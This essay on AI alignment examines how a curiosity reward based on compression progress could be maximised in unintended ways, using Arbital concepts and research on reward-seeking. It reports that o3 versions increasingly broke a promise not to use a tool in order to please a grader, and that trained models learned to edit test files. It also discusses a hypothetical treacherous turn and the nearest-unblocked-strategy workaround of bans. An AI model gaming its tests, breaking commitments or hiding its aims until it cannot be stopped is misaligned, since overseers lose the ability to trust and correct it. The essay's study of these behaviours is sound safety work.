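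These explanations are speculative, and Arbital itself calls them psychologizing. The first two also fit Schmidhuber rather badly. He had already identified two dull ways to exploit simpler rewards, watching noise and sitting in a dark room. He seems to have missed a combination of the two, where the data starts out as noise and ends up as simple as the dark room.

Arbital also lists a simpler explanation, that people confuse a helpful policy with the optimal one. Schmidhuber's examples show only that science is helpful.

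The option Schmidhuber missed is so odd for a mathematical reason. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how the highest-scoring option tends to be an extreme case that people wouldn't recognise as what they asked for. It credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Bill Hibbard, for example, proposed training AIs on pictures of smiling people so that the AIs would make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces would produce the most smiles.

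Compression progress doesn't constrain what the data is about, so the highest-scoring data can be about nothing. An unforeseen maximum doesn't have to be this extreme. If tax forms had turned out to be the best source of compression progress, Schmidhuber would still have overlooked them, but studying them would have been a fairly ordinary activity.

### Three premises about the goal and the options

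The counterexample relies on four premises, and the first is that U and V differ. Arbital's general argument is that human values are complicated, so a simple formula won't capture them, just as nobody should expect a 1,000-byte program to reproduce *Hamlet*. The counterexample only needs U and V to differ in one case, so this premise can hold even if values are simpler than Arbital claims. After the first hour, the machine teaches the agent nothing except random keys, so anyone who rejects the premise here would have to think that collecting random keys is about as valuable as doing science.

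Arbital suggests that some people resist this point because it sounds like an insult to a noble goal, which it calls the "apple pie problem". Saying that a universe containing only apple pie would be a poor one is not a criticism of apple pie.

The second premise is that the agent searches more widely than the designer. This is quite a modest assumption here and doesn't require superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggested the machine during the questions after a talk, and an agent as inventive as one audience member could find the same option with a lifetime to think about it.

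The third premise is that the agent can carry out π₀. Any ordinary computer can encrypt a stream of 1s, but a robot in a room full of wooden blocks has no computer, so its best option may really be to study the blocks.

Someone who watched that robot could easily conclude that the reward worked. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this kind of mistake, where a test misleads the designer because the AI behaves well with few options and badly once it has more. An unforeseen maximum undermines the designer's prediction instead. The formulas for the two are almost the same, except that in a context disaster Π_N contains the agent's options during development and Π_M its options later.

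Compression progress seems especially prone to context disasters. The machine has only a small advantage for a young agent, so early tests would probably look good even if a computer were available. Arbital also describes a worse case, a treacherous turn, in which the AI foresees that its programmers would object and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. A curious agent would have a reason to do this if it expected the programmers to take its machine away.

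### Do trained agents maximise their reward?

The fourth premise is that the agent maximises U. The ideal agent in Schmidhuber's paper does so by definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error might not.

Some alignment researchers argue that people misunderstand what reward does in training. In many common methods, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and those processes need not include any thought about reward. An agent rewarded for the compression progress it made by examining unfamiliar objects might just end up with a taste for unfamiliar objects. If someone then offered it an encrypting machine, it might look at the machine for a while and move on. Training that selects for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who use contraception.

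I find this convincing as an argument that reward-maximising is not inevitable.

 The argument doesn't show that it is unlikely, though, and experiments can now say something about that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from one training run that included no safety training. In this kind of run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help its users behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers tested cases where the two conflict.

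They took two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and company leaders who preferred single ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. The difference between the two copies' code showed whose preferences the model followed more. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

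After testing punctuation, Højmark and colleagues tested a more serious behavior, breaking a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could only finish its task by using that tool. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, they described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

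| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results come from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on some of the coding tests. Siding with a grader is also much less than searching every available option for the highest score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that their risks differ. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss the fourth premise by claiming that training never produces an interest in reward.

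The premise may be more plausible for a curious agent than for most, because an agent built to explore everything would get very diverse training. Højmark and colleagues expect training to favour attention to the grader because it earns reward in many environments, while a habit suited to one task earns reward only in that task. *Physics of RL* reports a toy model in which more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rare.

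### Exploits that turn up in training

Language models already exploit their rewards in simpler ways. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed automatic tests. Both learned to edit the test files. In Arbital's terms, U was passing the tests, V was working code, and editing the test files scored well on U without providing V.

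When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, the average difference in the grader's favour on one coding choice was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the altered version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the altered gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than a single trick.

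Editing a test file is an easy exploit to learn because it takes a few steps and gives reward immediately. An encrypting machine gives no reward until it is finished, so an agent that learned only by trial and error might never build one. An agent that could plan would foresee the reward for finishing it.

The evidence also differs. Once a model has edited its tests, the designer has proof that it can and can protect the files. But a clean training run provides little evidence about options the model never tried. Designers can use an argument like Yudkowsky's to anticipate those options before anyone builds the agent, but the argument depends on all four premises.

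### Would an intelligent agent know better?

Many people's first objection is that an agent clever enough to build the machine would surely realise that Schmidhuber hadn't meant this. Loosemore (2014) developed a version of this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, against scenarios such as an AI that makes people happy by forcibly rewiring their brains.

Loosemore argues that these scenarios are contradictory. A superintelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and its designers make mistakes. If the designers told it that its plan resulted from such a mistake, it could only carry on by treating its own reasoning as infallible, which it would know to be false. He thinks it would more likely redesign itself to take more context into account.

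This is a good argument against an agent that never reconsiders its factual beliefs. But the curious agent hasn't made a factual mistake, since it correctly predicts that the machine will save more bits than a telescope would. It may also know that Schmidhuber hoped for science, but the formula doesn't reward it for fulfilling that hope.

Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and decides whether to follow it. An agent has no second set of motives unless someone builds one in. It can understand an intention through prediction alone, but to adopt that intention it needs a goal that refers to it.

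Loosemore answers that designers could build them in, with code that checks the agent's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a good idea, but warns that an agent told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by altering their brains. Loosemore asks why an agent that has to check before acting would alter anyone's brain before checking. His question seems fair, and the answer depends on the code. A rule that requires approval before any action is harder to exploit in this way than an instruction to maximise a satisfaction score.

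He also expects the problem to occur only in rigid, logic-based systems, and not in systems that weigh many loose constraints at once, as brains and neural networks do. The evidence from o3, a neural network, counts against this. In one transcript, the late version's reasoning included both that the company's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would only run the tests. It then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as a striking example, but the 87% figure shows that the behavior was common under those conditions.

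### Banning the machine

Suppose Schmidhuber had accepted the objection and added a large penalty for encryption. The agent could switch to a pseudorandom number generator and look at the seed afterwards. If he banned such generators as well, it could have a computer multiply large prime numbers, study the products and then ask for the primes.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this pattern with an AI that is supposed to make people happy. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. After they ban every listed drug, it starts designing a new one, and later it considers paying humans to administer heroin. Each ban removes one policy without changing why that policy scored well.

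Bans can work when the designer can check every alternative. In tic-tac-toe, an agent forbidden to play in the centre has no other square that is almost the centre. The real world has far more options that are close to a banned one. For compression progress, a complete ban would have to cover any data that looks random until the agent learns a short secret. Such a ban could also cover an ancient text in an unknown script, which a curious agent ought to study.

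### Arbital's remedies

Arbital lists several approaches that don't rely on banning bad policies one at a time. It presents most of them as partial measures.

Conservative goals allow only policies that resemble approved examples, rather than banning specific ones. A curious agent might be allowed to use telescopes and microscopes but not to build new sources of data. If the designers drew the boundary well, this would stop the agent from building the machine, but it would also stop it from inventing a kind of experiment they hadn't thought of.

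A limited task seems a better fit than having the agent maximise compression progress over its lifetime. The designer could ask the agent to find a shorter description of one existing set of measurements and then stop. Encrypted 1s wouldn't help, because they aren't in the set. The agent would still do some useful science, though someone else would have to choose the questions.

Mild optimisation means not pushing for the highest possible score. The obvious way to do this is to set a target. An agent with a target of 10 million bits an hour can reach it just as well with an encrypting machine as with anything else. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that the agent might also reach its target by building another agent that does maximise.

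Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is more promising. Roughly, it picks at random from the highest-scoring outcomes, for example the top 1%, among those that might ordinarily occur. Suppose one in a million of all these ordinary outcomes involves an encrypting machine. Even if every one of them falls in the top 1%, the quantilizer would pick one only once in 10,000 tries. But a great scientific discovery may be just as rare, and then the quantilizer would seldom pick that either. Arbital raises a similar concern about good outcomes that are unlikely to begin with.

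An imitation-based agent copies what a reference human would do. If that human is a physicist, the agent won't spend its time watching encrypted 1s, because physicists don't do that. The agent doesn't need compression progress as a goal, but it also has little reason to go beyond what the physicist would do.

The last approach is to have the agent learn its utility function instead of having the designer write it. A learned function could reflect much more of what people value than a formula about bits. Arbital warns that its highest-scoring option may still be one nobody foresaw, especially after the agent becomes more capable.

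In a comment on Arbital's article about bans, a reader named Paul argued that these problems are mainly a reason not to build agents with explicitly defined goals, and that reasonable people wouldn't try to fix such designs with penalties. The reply was that the alternatives would probably also search for a maximum somewhere inside. The o3 results partly support that worry, since the model became more responsive to its grader even though no one wrote that goal into it.
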